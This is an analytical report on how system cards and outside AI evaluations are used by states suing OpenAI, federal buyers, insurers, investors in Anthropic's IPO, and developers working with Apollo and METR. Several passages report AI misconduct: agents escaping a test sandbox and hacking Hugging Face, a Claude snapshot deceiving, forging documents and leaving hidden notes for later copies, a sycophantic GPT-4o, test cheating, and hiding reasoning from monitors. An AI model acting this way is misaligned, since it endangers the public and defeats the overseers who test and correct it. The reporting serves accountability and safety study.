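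In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, the state accuses OpenAI and Altman of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's safety. It quotes OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, which said the model might respond to unsafe input by "giving advice on committing crimes". Florida's lawyers conclude that OpenAI had known about the danger for years.

What OpenAI knew could affect how much it has to pay. Under Florida's consumer law, each wilful violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI's old admission of the risk is useful evidence of wilfulness, but it is weaker than it looks in the complaint, because the same passage went on to describe how the company was trying to reduce the problem.

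Florida also alleges that OpenAI made no effort to tell the public about ChatGPT's dangers, yet it quotes a document that OpenAI had put on its website three years earlier. The two claims are compatible only if ordinary users can't reasonably be expected to read technical reports. That is a fair assumption, given how few people read software licences, but it would be awkward for any developer that hoped to treat a system card as a warning to its customers. If a court agreed with Florida, the document would be proof of what OpenAI knew but would not count as notice to the public.

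Only one of the 128 footnotes in the complaint's factual section cites the technical report. Florida relies far more on journalism (especially a *New Yorker* article about Altman), academic studies and other people's lawsuits, including the Raine family's. Since the state had plenty of other grounds to sue, this use of the report is symbolic, at least until a court relies on the sentence to set a penalty.

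More states sued OpenAI in October. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) names Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, they allege, among other things, that OpenAI misled users about whether it had tested ChatGPT's safety adequately. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports that Texas also sued, alleging that OpenAI had marketed an undertrained product as reliable and safe.

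System cards could matter a good deal in these cases, even years after their release, because they hold OpenAI's fullest public account of its testing. A state could compare a card with internal records to look for tests that OpenAI described but didn't properly carry out. OpenAI could point to weaknesses it had disclosed.

### When the trouble is inside the company

Officials showed much less interest in system cards after the most serious incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

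Fifteen state attorneys general sent Altman the *Multistate Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) on August 3. The letter draws on news reports, Hugging Face's technical account of the attack and OpenAI's post about it. It does not cite the GPT-5.6 system card, though OpenAI had published it that summer. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of internal material, including records of earlier break-ins, staff complaints about safeguards, and notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself.

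A system card wasn't much use to the attorneys general. Cards describe models as released, with their safeguards in place, but OpenAI had deliberately run this test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. One of the models had not been publicly released. The attorneys general also wanted to find out who at OpenAI had known what, and when, and the evidence for that is in messages and logs.

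They also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it ran the tests safely. The request is understandable after an escape, but developers use these tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, and the results make up much of the cyber chapter in a system card. If OpenAI had stopped testing for long, regulators would have learned less from its next system card about the risk that worried them.

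California went further: Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him as blaming a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state sued under unfair-competition and nuisance law, and the complaint's caption does not mention SB 53.

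California also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one it had commissioned, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. The company was citing its publications as evidence of openness, but Bonta wanted the records behind them.

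Other attorneys general had already taken the same approach. In June a group of them demanded internal documents from OpenAI about consumer data and the safety of minors, according to *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (Miller, 2026). Officials with subpoena power have a good reason to skip the public documents. Those documents may still help investigators decide what to ask for, but nobody outside the office would see them used that way.

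### Is a missing card worse than a bad one?

If officials cared only whether a card existed, they would react strongly to a missing one and ignore bad news in the others. The cases don't bear this out:

| Case | What people reacted to | Kind of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British parliamentarians and Gemini 2.5 Pro | A missing card | No contents to use; perhaps symbolic |
| Midas Project and SB 53 | A possible gap between OpenAI's framework and its disclosures at release | Instrumental for the watchdog, unknown for the attorney general |
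| Financial officials and Claude Mythos | Anthropic's announcement and the AI Security Institute's tests | Conceptual, perhaps instrumental for the tests |
| The Raine family's lawyers | Two scores for GPT-4o | Symbolic for the decision to sue, instrumental for one allegation |
| Florida's attorney general | One sentence in a 2023 technical report | Symbolic |
| Fifteen attorneys general and the Hugging Face attack | News and incident reports | No visible use of a card |

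Only the Gemini protest was about a missing card. It drew the most politicians but ended in a letter. The Raine family, Florida and the Midas Project all used something OpenAI had written. Half a dozen cases are too few to support a general rule. The comparison is also uneven, because frontier developers now publish a card with most major releases, so officials have few chances to react to a missing one.

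The cases better fit the explanation that authorities respond to harm or the threat of it. The states sued after deaths and a cyberattack, and the bank supervisors met because a model could find flaws in software that banks depend on. Where a document mattered, it usually served later as evidence about a problem somebody had already found another way. The Midas Project's complaint is an exception, since the group found the alleged violation by reading documents, but officials took the least public action in that case.

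SB 53 could still make missing cards more important, because an official can prove in an afternoon that a report is absent, while proving that a developer misdescribed a test may take months and a subpoena. An overstretched office might sensibly start with the missing reports. But California's officials have more reason to read the reports closely than New York City's regulator had with hiring audits. California's attorney general can also act on misleading statements, whereas the city's regulator had no power over a bad ratio in an audit.

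### What leaves no trace

The public record shows some uses far more often than others. Lawyers have to put their allegations in writing, and most complaints become public. When AI Office staff question a developer about its model report, they do so in confidence, so outsiders will not see the exchange even if it concerns a test result that is also cited in a lawsuit.

The public record can give a very distorted picture of who uses model reports and cards. Suppose that in one year officials change 50 decisions because of something in a report or card, and 2% of those changes become public, while lawyers cite cards in five lawsuits, all public. Someone who searched the record would find one official decision and five lawsuits, and might conclude that cards matter mainly in court, although official use was ten times as common.

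Decisions not to act are even harder to see. After the Midas Project's complaint, a lawyer in the California attorney general's office may have spent two weeks with the GPT-5.3-Codex card, decided that OpenAI's reading of its framework was reasonable, and closed the file. That would be instrumental use. But nobody there may have opened the card at all. The office refused to comment, which is equally consistent with both possibilities.

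Citations can also suggest more reading than took place. A lawyer can find a sentence by keyword search and quote it without reading the rest, and a minister can repeat a test result from a briefing note. So the public cases can show that some people in authority have used particular findings, but not how often officials read whole documents.

The AI Office is best placed to fill the gap because it receives model reports directly and talks to the developers who write them. Once a year it could publish how many reports it received, how many it questioned, and how many of those exchanges ended with a developer repeating a test, adding a safeguard or delaying a release. It could do this without naming companies or revealing results. Some developers would have made the same changes anyway, so the office would also need to record what each one had planned before it asked any questions.

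## Buyers, insurers and investors: what purchasing and financial records show

Buyers, insurers and investors usually can't force a developer to hand over internal records, but they can refuse to buy, insure or invest. Their decisions leave paperwork, such as invitations to bid, insurance policies and share prospectuses, that shows what someone asked for and occasionally what they relied on.

### What US agencies have to request

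The US government has made collecting cards part of its purchasing rules. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. In December 2025 he issued memo M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things whenever they invite bids for a large language model:

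- the developer's acceptable use policy
- model, system or data cards
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that break the government's principles

The principles come from a July 2025 order by President Trump called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. A model should be politically neutral and truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty. Agencies must get enough information from the vendor to decide whether a model complies.

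This gives officials a fairly narrow reason to read a card. An official could read the parts of the Fable 5.1 card on political bias and honesty, skip the 31 pages on catastrophic risks, and still do what Vought asked. Agencies may also use the documents to compare bids more generally, but only if they include suitable criteria in the solicitation.

For some uses, an agency can ask for more, such as the vendor's standing instructions to the model, the methods and results of its bias tests, and any changes it made to satisfy a foreign government. This information would probably help an official judge neutrality more than most of a system card. Vought acknowledged that agencies often buy through resellers and then depend on the developer's cooperation for information. This is less of a problem for system cards, because frontier developers publish them.

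Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy set out its policy in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8. Solicitations should ask for model documentation and seven other items, including minimum accuracy thresholds, a plan for bias testing and security certifications. AI systems must pass validation tests before staff use them. If a system could seriously affect people's rights or safety, the chief AI officer must agree in writing before the department awards the contract, and lawyers and cybersecurity staff must also review it.

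The order of these steps limits how officials can use a card. The office that wants the AI normally completes an impact assessment before it issues the solicitation, when vendors haven't yet sent their documents. Officials could use a card later, when they consider approving high-impact systems, but the department doesn't assign anyone to read the cards or record the findings. For now it also exempts the contracts under which outside organisations run its national laboratories.

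Neither document shows that anyone reads the cards, and an agency could probably satisfy the request by filing a PDF. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes a procurement practitioner, Arrieta, who saw a different benefit in the memo, which is that it gives officials "top cover" to ask vendors harder questions. City officials described similar conversations around the GovAI FactSheet. Arrieta, however, was speaking in the month the memo came out, and so was predicting how officials would use it.

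Award decisions would be a better place to look. If an agency scored bids partly on documentation, its evaluators' notes should show whether a system card raised or lowered a score. When a losing bidder protests to the Government Accountability Office, the office often describes in its published decision how the agency scored the bids. A decision showing that an agency had lowered a vendor's score because of a result in the vendor's card would be good evidence of instrumental use.

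Agencies' decisions about buying xAI's model Grok could show whether officials read its system card. A coalition of civil-society groups warned the budget office that buying or deploying Grok would violate the neutrality order, according to an article in Lawfare. If an agency rejected Grok and cited xAI's own test results, we would know that somebody had read them. We would learn much less from a purchase, since officials might have read the card carefully and disagreed with the coalition. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, so there is about a year left to collect such cases.

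### How companies pick a model

Private companies rarely publish their purchasing files, and much of the survey evidence comes from firms with money at stake. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes a November 2025 Menlo Ventures survey of 495 US business decision-makers. Menlo estimated that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on large language models, up from 12% in 2023. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it had a reason to like this result. Spending shares also don't show whether companies chose Claude because of its coding skill or because of what they read in its system card.

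Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that also invests in AI developers, asked more about buyers' reasons in its 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers. Security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy as criteria for choosing a model. Companies used public benchmark rankings as a first filter, then tested models on their own data. A system card could help a little with the filtering, and its prompt-injection figures bear on security. But a company that can run its own tests will usually find them more relevant than the developer's.

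To measure how much buyers value documentation, an independent researcher could show purchasing managers pairs of fictional models that differ in price, security certification and whether an outsider has evaluated them, and ask which they would buy. If managers were equally likely to pick an evaluated model at $11 and an otherwise identical unevaluated one at $10, the evaluation would be worth about 10% of the price to them. The researcher could measure the value of a system card or a week's free trial in the same way. Asking managers directly how much they value documentation wouldn't settle the question, because almost all of them would say they value it.

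### Questions a card doesn't answer

Before a hospital or bank signs, somebody has to review the contract, and most of that person's questions are not about test results:

| Reviewer's question | Where the answer normally is | What a system card could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long does the vendor keep our data, and may it train on them? | Data terms | Very little |
| Who pays if a wrong answer causes a loss? | Liability and indemnity clauses | How often the model failed in particular tests |
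| Can we inspect the vendor's controls? | Audit clause | Who tested the model, and some of what they found |
| Will the vendor warn us before it changes the model? | Notice clause | A description of each major new model once it is out |

A card gives every reader the same account of what a developer found out about a model, while a contract contains promises to one customer. Those promises vary with the customer's bargaining power and with whether it buys directly or through a cloud company. A customer can sue for breach of contract if the vendor keeps data for longer than it promised, but it would be much harder to sue because a model did worse on the customer's documents than in the developer's tests. The Department of Energy also tells its officials to use contract terms to settle who owns government data and to stop vendors from training commercial products on them without permission.

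Terms like these can affect sales. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* lists data retention for Fable as one of several causes of Anthropic's relatively weak third quarter of 2026. This is one analyst's explanation, but it suggests that some customers cared about a matter that 212 pages of test results couldn't resolve.

Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, argue that a card can still help with risk reviews. They think the section on limits and known biases is the most useful, because a company can add human checks where it knows a model is weak. They also propose giving each known hazard an identification number and recording which ones the developer has fixed, as the software industry does for security flaws. They say the current lack of a standard format confuses companies trying to compare products.

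All five work for Red Hat, which sells AI software to businesses, and they reason from what adopters ought to need, not from observing what adopters choose. Still, their hazard numbers would be useful in contracts. A bank could require its vendor to report any new numbered hazard within a week, but it would find it hard to write a clause about a 49-page alignment assessment.

### Insurers that test and insurers that exclude

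Insurers have a financial reason to care about evaluations, since a badly chosen customer costs them money. Some already base AI cover on an outside test. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling AI liability cover in 2025 with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. It assesses a customer's AI system before offering a policy, and the policy can pay out if the system later performs much worse. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% might qualify. Armilla therefore uses the assessment both to help decide whether to offer cover and as the baseline for a claim. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered performance guarantees for AI on a similar basis since 2018. A newer firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, ties cover for AI agents to audits against a standard it developed itself.

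This is instrumental use of an evaluation, but not of a system card, because the insurer wants to know how the customer's product performs with its own data and instructions. These companies also have an interest in persuading people that their tests predict losses, because they sell or arrange the testing as well as the insurance.

Other insurers exclude generative AI from their coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to do this in general liability policies by adding standard clauses written by the data company Verisk. These exclusions apply equally to well-tested and untested chatbots, so a good evaluation doesn't help the customer.

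The economic case for testing is fairly strong if the tests work. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 1% chance each year of a $10 million claim, and the other half have a 5% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everybody at least $300,000 a year to cover the expected claims. If a test could separate them, the safer customers would pay only $100,000, so the test would be worth up to $200,000 a year to each of them.

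The insurer also needs to know that customers who pass make fewer claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between annual claim rates of 1% and 5%, it would need about 280 policies in each group for a year. That is feasible for customer-service chatbots but not for frontier developers, because there are so few of them and the losses people fear most have never happened.

Anthropic seems to have a version of this problem. It says it may be unable to insure itself adequately against lawsuits over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

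A system card could be more useful to an insurer with many customers who rely on the same model. One fault in that model might cause thousands of claims at once, and the insurer couldn't learn how likely this is by testing each customer's product separately. An external evaluation of the model might give the insurer some idea of the likelihood, and the insurer could then limit how many policies it sells to users of that model.

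### Ninety-three pages of risks

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. American companies must submit this form before selling shares to the public, and its prospectus must describe the main risks to investors. Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to these risks, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

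Anthropic's IPO documents describe safety testing as something that could go wrong. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes an earlier draft in which Anthropic called models' awareness of its tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In the October filing, Anthropic warned that AI might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that the company might also discover some abilities only after release, and then have to withdraw or retrain a model at significant expense. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that the company describes its release decisions as judgement calls and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

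Anthropic uses test results in its system cards to support releasing a model, and in these passages it warns investors that such tests could miss something important. The two positions are compatible, and the warning has a legal purpose. If a model caused a disaster and the shares collapsed, investors would find it harder to argue that Anthropic had hidden the danger. Its lawyers therefore had a reason to list every weakness they could think of, so the passages are weak evidence of how worried the company is, though they are better evidence that it thinks a failed evaluation could hurt its business.

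Readers disagree about how frank the filing is. Wang and Soni note that few companies, if any, have warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction. Mowshowitz, who read the filing as closely as he reads system cards, thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and mentioning existential risk only briefly. They may have had different comparisons in mind, since the filing is startling for a prospectus but milder than what Anthropic and its staff have written elsewhere.

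In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that the company had said little about risks to people other than investors, and called for a second prospectus for the public. A system card already serves part of that purpose, but it describes one model rather than the company's overall effect on society.

The prospectus may also bring some of the cards' contents to people who would never read a card. Investors could learn from it that models might resist being shut down or behave in ways resembling blackmail. Anthropic had reported a blackmail test in its Claude Opus 4 card more than a year earlier.

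### What analysts tell investors

Published investment advice on Anthropic has focused on topics other than system cards and third-party evaluations. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a guide to the revised prospectus, opens with the danger of Anthropic losing its technical lead, competition for computing power, reliance on chips from Taiwan, and $895.4 billion in spending commitments. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes named computing power and energy as the biggest hurdles, followed by customers' trust in the product's accuracy. He said he didn't see regulation as a hurdle.

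Analysts use test results when they bear on sales. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave Anthropic 9.0 for "moat durability", its ability to hold off competitors. It cited SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming skill on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Developers often publish such scores in their system cards, so an analyst might well consult a card for them, but could find them in the capabilities chapter without reading the rest.

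Safety ratings have had no obvious effect on what investors will pay. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentator's blog post, points out that SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. The company's valuation then rose by more than $900 billion. This is suggestive at most, because revenue was growing extremely fast and could have outweighed any effect of the rating. Some investors may even have welcomed the changes behind the lower score. SaferAI made the first cut after Anthropic replaced some numerical safety thresholds with looser ones, which give a company fewer reasons to delay a product.

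Even an investor who took evaluations seriously might not visibly move the share price. Suppose a fund manager thinks there is a 5% chance of an incident that would cut Anthropic's value by 30%, then reads an outside evaluation and lowers that estimate to 3%. The shares should be worth about 0.6% more to the manager (2% of 30%). For a company worth $1.5 trillion, the low end of the estimates before the offering, that is $9 billion. But Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that a disappointing revenue figure had cut Anthropic's expected value by about 4%. A 0.6% change could easily go unnoticed among movements of that size.

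An evaluation of the risk that AI kills everyone has almost no value as financial information, however much it matters to investors personally, because they can't profit from predicting that outcome. Mowshowitz remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case. Lenders should care somewhat more than shareholders about severe but survivable accidents, because they can lose their money if a lawsuit ruins the company but don't share in the profits if things go very well. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade. If the rating agency's analysts used an evaluation to reach that rating, it would be one of the more consequential uses of such a document, and their working papers would be the place to check.

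Shareholders sometimes press a company by proposing resolutions at its annual meeting, but this will be difficult at Anthropic. Its founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so they could defeat a resolution calling for more outside evaluation even if every other shareholder supported it. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, generally chooses a majority of the board. Public investors can mostly only decide whether to hold the shares.

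### Information about the company

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, campaigners and academics, thinks investors need a different kind of disclosure. In 2026 it published draft recommendations on what companies should report about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. The draft is meant to help companies identify "material" impacts, risks and opportunities, meaning that leaving them out could reasonably be expected to affect a reader's decision.

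Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that benchmark results may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. An investor would learn more from knowing where a company's biggest risks are, how its strategy compares with its competitors', and which executives and directors are responsible for managing risk. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want reports published on a regular schedule, in a format that lets readers compare companies. System cards do neither very well, because developers release each one with a product and choose most of the tests themselves.

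Wallace and Allison-Hope both disclose an interest in the matter. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope consults for it. Both have also spent decades in sustainability reporting, a field that would gain work from new reporting standards.

Their argument is right about most safety tests, since few investors could turn a biologist's score of 2 out of 4 into a view about next year's profits. But it is too sweeping about benchmarks in general, as PitchBook's use of a coding test shows. A single result can also be material to investors if it threatens revenue, for example if an evaluator found that safeguards failed so badly that the developer would have to withdraw its main product. A company report could mention that finding and refer readers to the card for details, which would give investors a reason to open it.

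### Could insurers and investors create demand for audits?

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers' safety practices but doesn't sell them. Its founder, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher. AVERI wants auditors to have enough access to check what the companies claim, and it argues that demand for audits can develop before a law requires them. An insurer could require an audit before covering a developer or a business that depends on its models. Investors could ask for one before investing billions of dollars, and large customers could do so before signing a contract.

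Insurers have the least leverage over frontier developers, the companies AVERI's case most needs them to influence. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026, according to Mowshowitz. A company that rich can pay most claims itself, so it could refuse an insurer's conditions and go without cover. A small firm that sells an AI receptionist to dentists can't do this. The policies that already depend on testing are for businesses that sell or use AI, and insurers' demands are more likely to reach frontier developers through those customers.

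Investors are also in a weak position to demand audits while they compete for shares. Anthropic, for example, had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June, and a fund that insisted on an audit risked losing its place to one that didn't, even if every fund wanted to see the results. Investors could ask for more if funding became scarce. Their private agreements may already include some access to test results, but those terms rarely become public.

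More outside testing wouldn't by itself show that AVERI was right about where demand comes from. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, even if its competitors don't. Anthropic could have made that commitment for several reasons unrelated to its insurers or shareholders. Its chief executive had already called for slower development at the frontier, and laws and public criticism added pressure in the same direction.

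Better terms after an audit would be more convincing evidence. If lenders cut the interest rate on $10 billion of debt by 0.1 percentage points because the developer had passed an audit, the developer would save $10 million a year, and any audit that cost less than that would pay for itself.

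## External evaluations and the developers that commission them

The developer normally reads an external evaluation before any insurer or regulator does, and is in the best position to act on it. It can retrain the model, add a safeguard, postpone the release or carry on as planned. Developers seldom publish the meeting notes that would show the reasons for their choice, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what developers and evaluators decide to tell them.

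### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic contracted with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Apollo tested an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved before training had finished. Anthropic reprinted Apollo's summary in the same system card that contained the widely reported blackmail test.

Apollo found more strategic deception in the snapshot than in any other frontier model it had studied. The model sometimes stuck to a lie when questioned afterwards. It also tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed and that the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but still advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

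Anthropic replied that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. It attributed most of this behaviour to a fault in the snapshot, which followed harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some tests used unconvincing company names, so Anthropic doubted that the results showed how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. It still called the increase in such behaviour over its previous model highly concerning.

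While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out of the model's training the only dataset with examples of this kind of harmful instruction. It didn't think this was the whole cause, and made several other changes to the training. In its own test, Anthropic told the model to help sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

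So Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had warned about, and it fixed much of the underlying problem. It's hard to credit Apollo with the fix, because Anthropic says it already knew about the behaviour. Apollo's report may have made the fix more urgent, but confirming that would require dated internal records. A developer also gives up very little by not releasing an early snapshot, since it would normally have kept training the model anyway.

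Asking Apollo to evaluate the finished model would have been a harder test, but Anthropic had no results from Apollo on that version. It relied on similar scenarios of its own to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" not to bring Apollo back, though they thought companies that admit no risks at all were far worse. The criticism seems fair, because a second test by Apollo could have produced evidence against the decision to release.

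Anthropic may simply have run out of time. It still deserves some credit for publishing such harsh advice, which it could have kept private.

### Doubts inside OpenAI

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 even though some expert testers on its own staff had doubts about it. The release shows how a developer weighed a vague warning against good test scores, though the warning did not come from an outside evaluator.

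OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

Before the launch, some testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI decided these results outweighed the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

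The users' approval was particularly poor evidence here because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI thought it had probably made the problem worse by starting to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An outside evaluator with only the same uneasy feeling might not have stopped the launch either, but a finding such as "the model praised 40 of 50 bad business plans" would have been much harder to dismiss.

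OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. The failed release, not the warnings before it, prompted this promise.

### Flaws found by government testers

Government testing led to a more straightforward repair. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American and British institutes had found security weaknesses in its products and that it had fixed them. Such a fix is easy to connect to the test because the tester describes a particular flaw and can check afterwards whether it is gone.

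Developers also have more reason to act on security flaws than on other findings. OpenAI doesn't want attackers to misuse its products, and it could fix the flaws without giving up a launch. The episode is good evidence that outside testers find problems a developer has missed, but it provides little evidence of what OpenAI would do if a tester advised it not to release a profitable model.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

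METR's work with Anthropic is unusually well documented because METR publishes its disagreements and describes how each review went. Much of this work is checking the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports. METR calls an issue critical if it would make METR reject the report's conclusion, and significant if it creates real doubt about a claim but would not make METR reject the conclusion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Between the two versions, Anthropic addressed many of METR's points, and METR added some new ones.

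A question from METR led Anthropic to find a mistake in what it had said about its training. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic monitors that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such thoughts down, the model may learn to hide them. Anthropic first told METR that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

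In this case, an outsider clearly changed what a developer believed about its own model, though Anthropic didn't change its verdict on the risk. Anthropic said it largely agreed with the reviews but didn't endorse every concern, and it published without waiting to settle the remaining disagreements.

The second review dealt with Claude Opus 4.6. METR received Anthropic's report on February 11, 2026, sent back a draft review two weeks later, and got a revised report on March 3. The revision resolved two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and told readers to rely on the first. Publishing both lets readers see what Anthropic changed after the draft review.

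METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objects mainly that Opus 4.6 might behave better when it can tell it is being tested. METR had also caught the model cheating in more than 10% of runs on one set of software tasks. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, but was uncertain about the claim that the model couldn't hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

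METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which 16 employees said whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it while believing there was a 40% chance. Anthropic also went back to the five people who had given other answers, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.

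METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but calls Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR agreed partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months and nobody had credibly reported it automating a risky field of science. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. METR also expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey.

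That admission matters if reviews are meant to restrain releases, because a reviewer working before the launch wouldn't have had those months of public use to draw on and might have reached the opposite verdict. METR started its official review of the Opus 4 report about three months after Anthropic released the model, so the review could only influence later models.

The most recent disagreement is over whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold in the company's safety policy. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR separately estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing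 about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement, in which he promised that the company would analyze where it stood against its policy. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 later that month. In its verdict, METR had called the risk low and hadn't asked for a delay, so the release doesn't mean that Anthropic ignored METR.

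### Access, time, money and the right to publish

In the early reviews, METR saw unredacted reports and could ask staff questions in a shared chat channel. For the 2025 review, it also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's official answers, to check for misrepresentation. It managed to interview only one before publishing, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

Anthropic could remove confidential material from the two spring 2026 reviews or veto them entirely. It did not use the veto, and the only redaction was a reworded passage about training. An unused veto can still make a reviewer cautious. However, METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. New York's employers, by contrast, could drop a bad hiring audit without anyone knowing it existed.

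METR's May 2026 report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

The terms became a public issue in October. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three planned levels:

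| Level | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, though Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | The evaluator, though Anthropic can redact |

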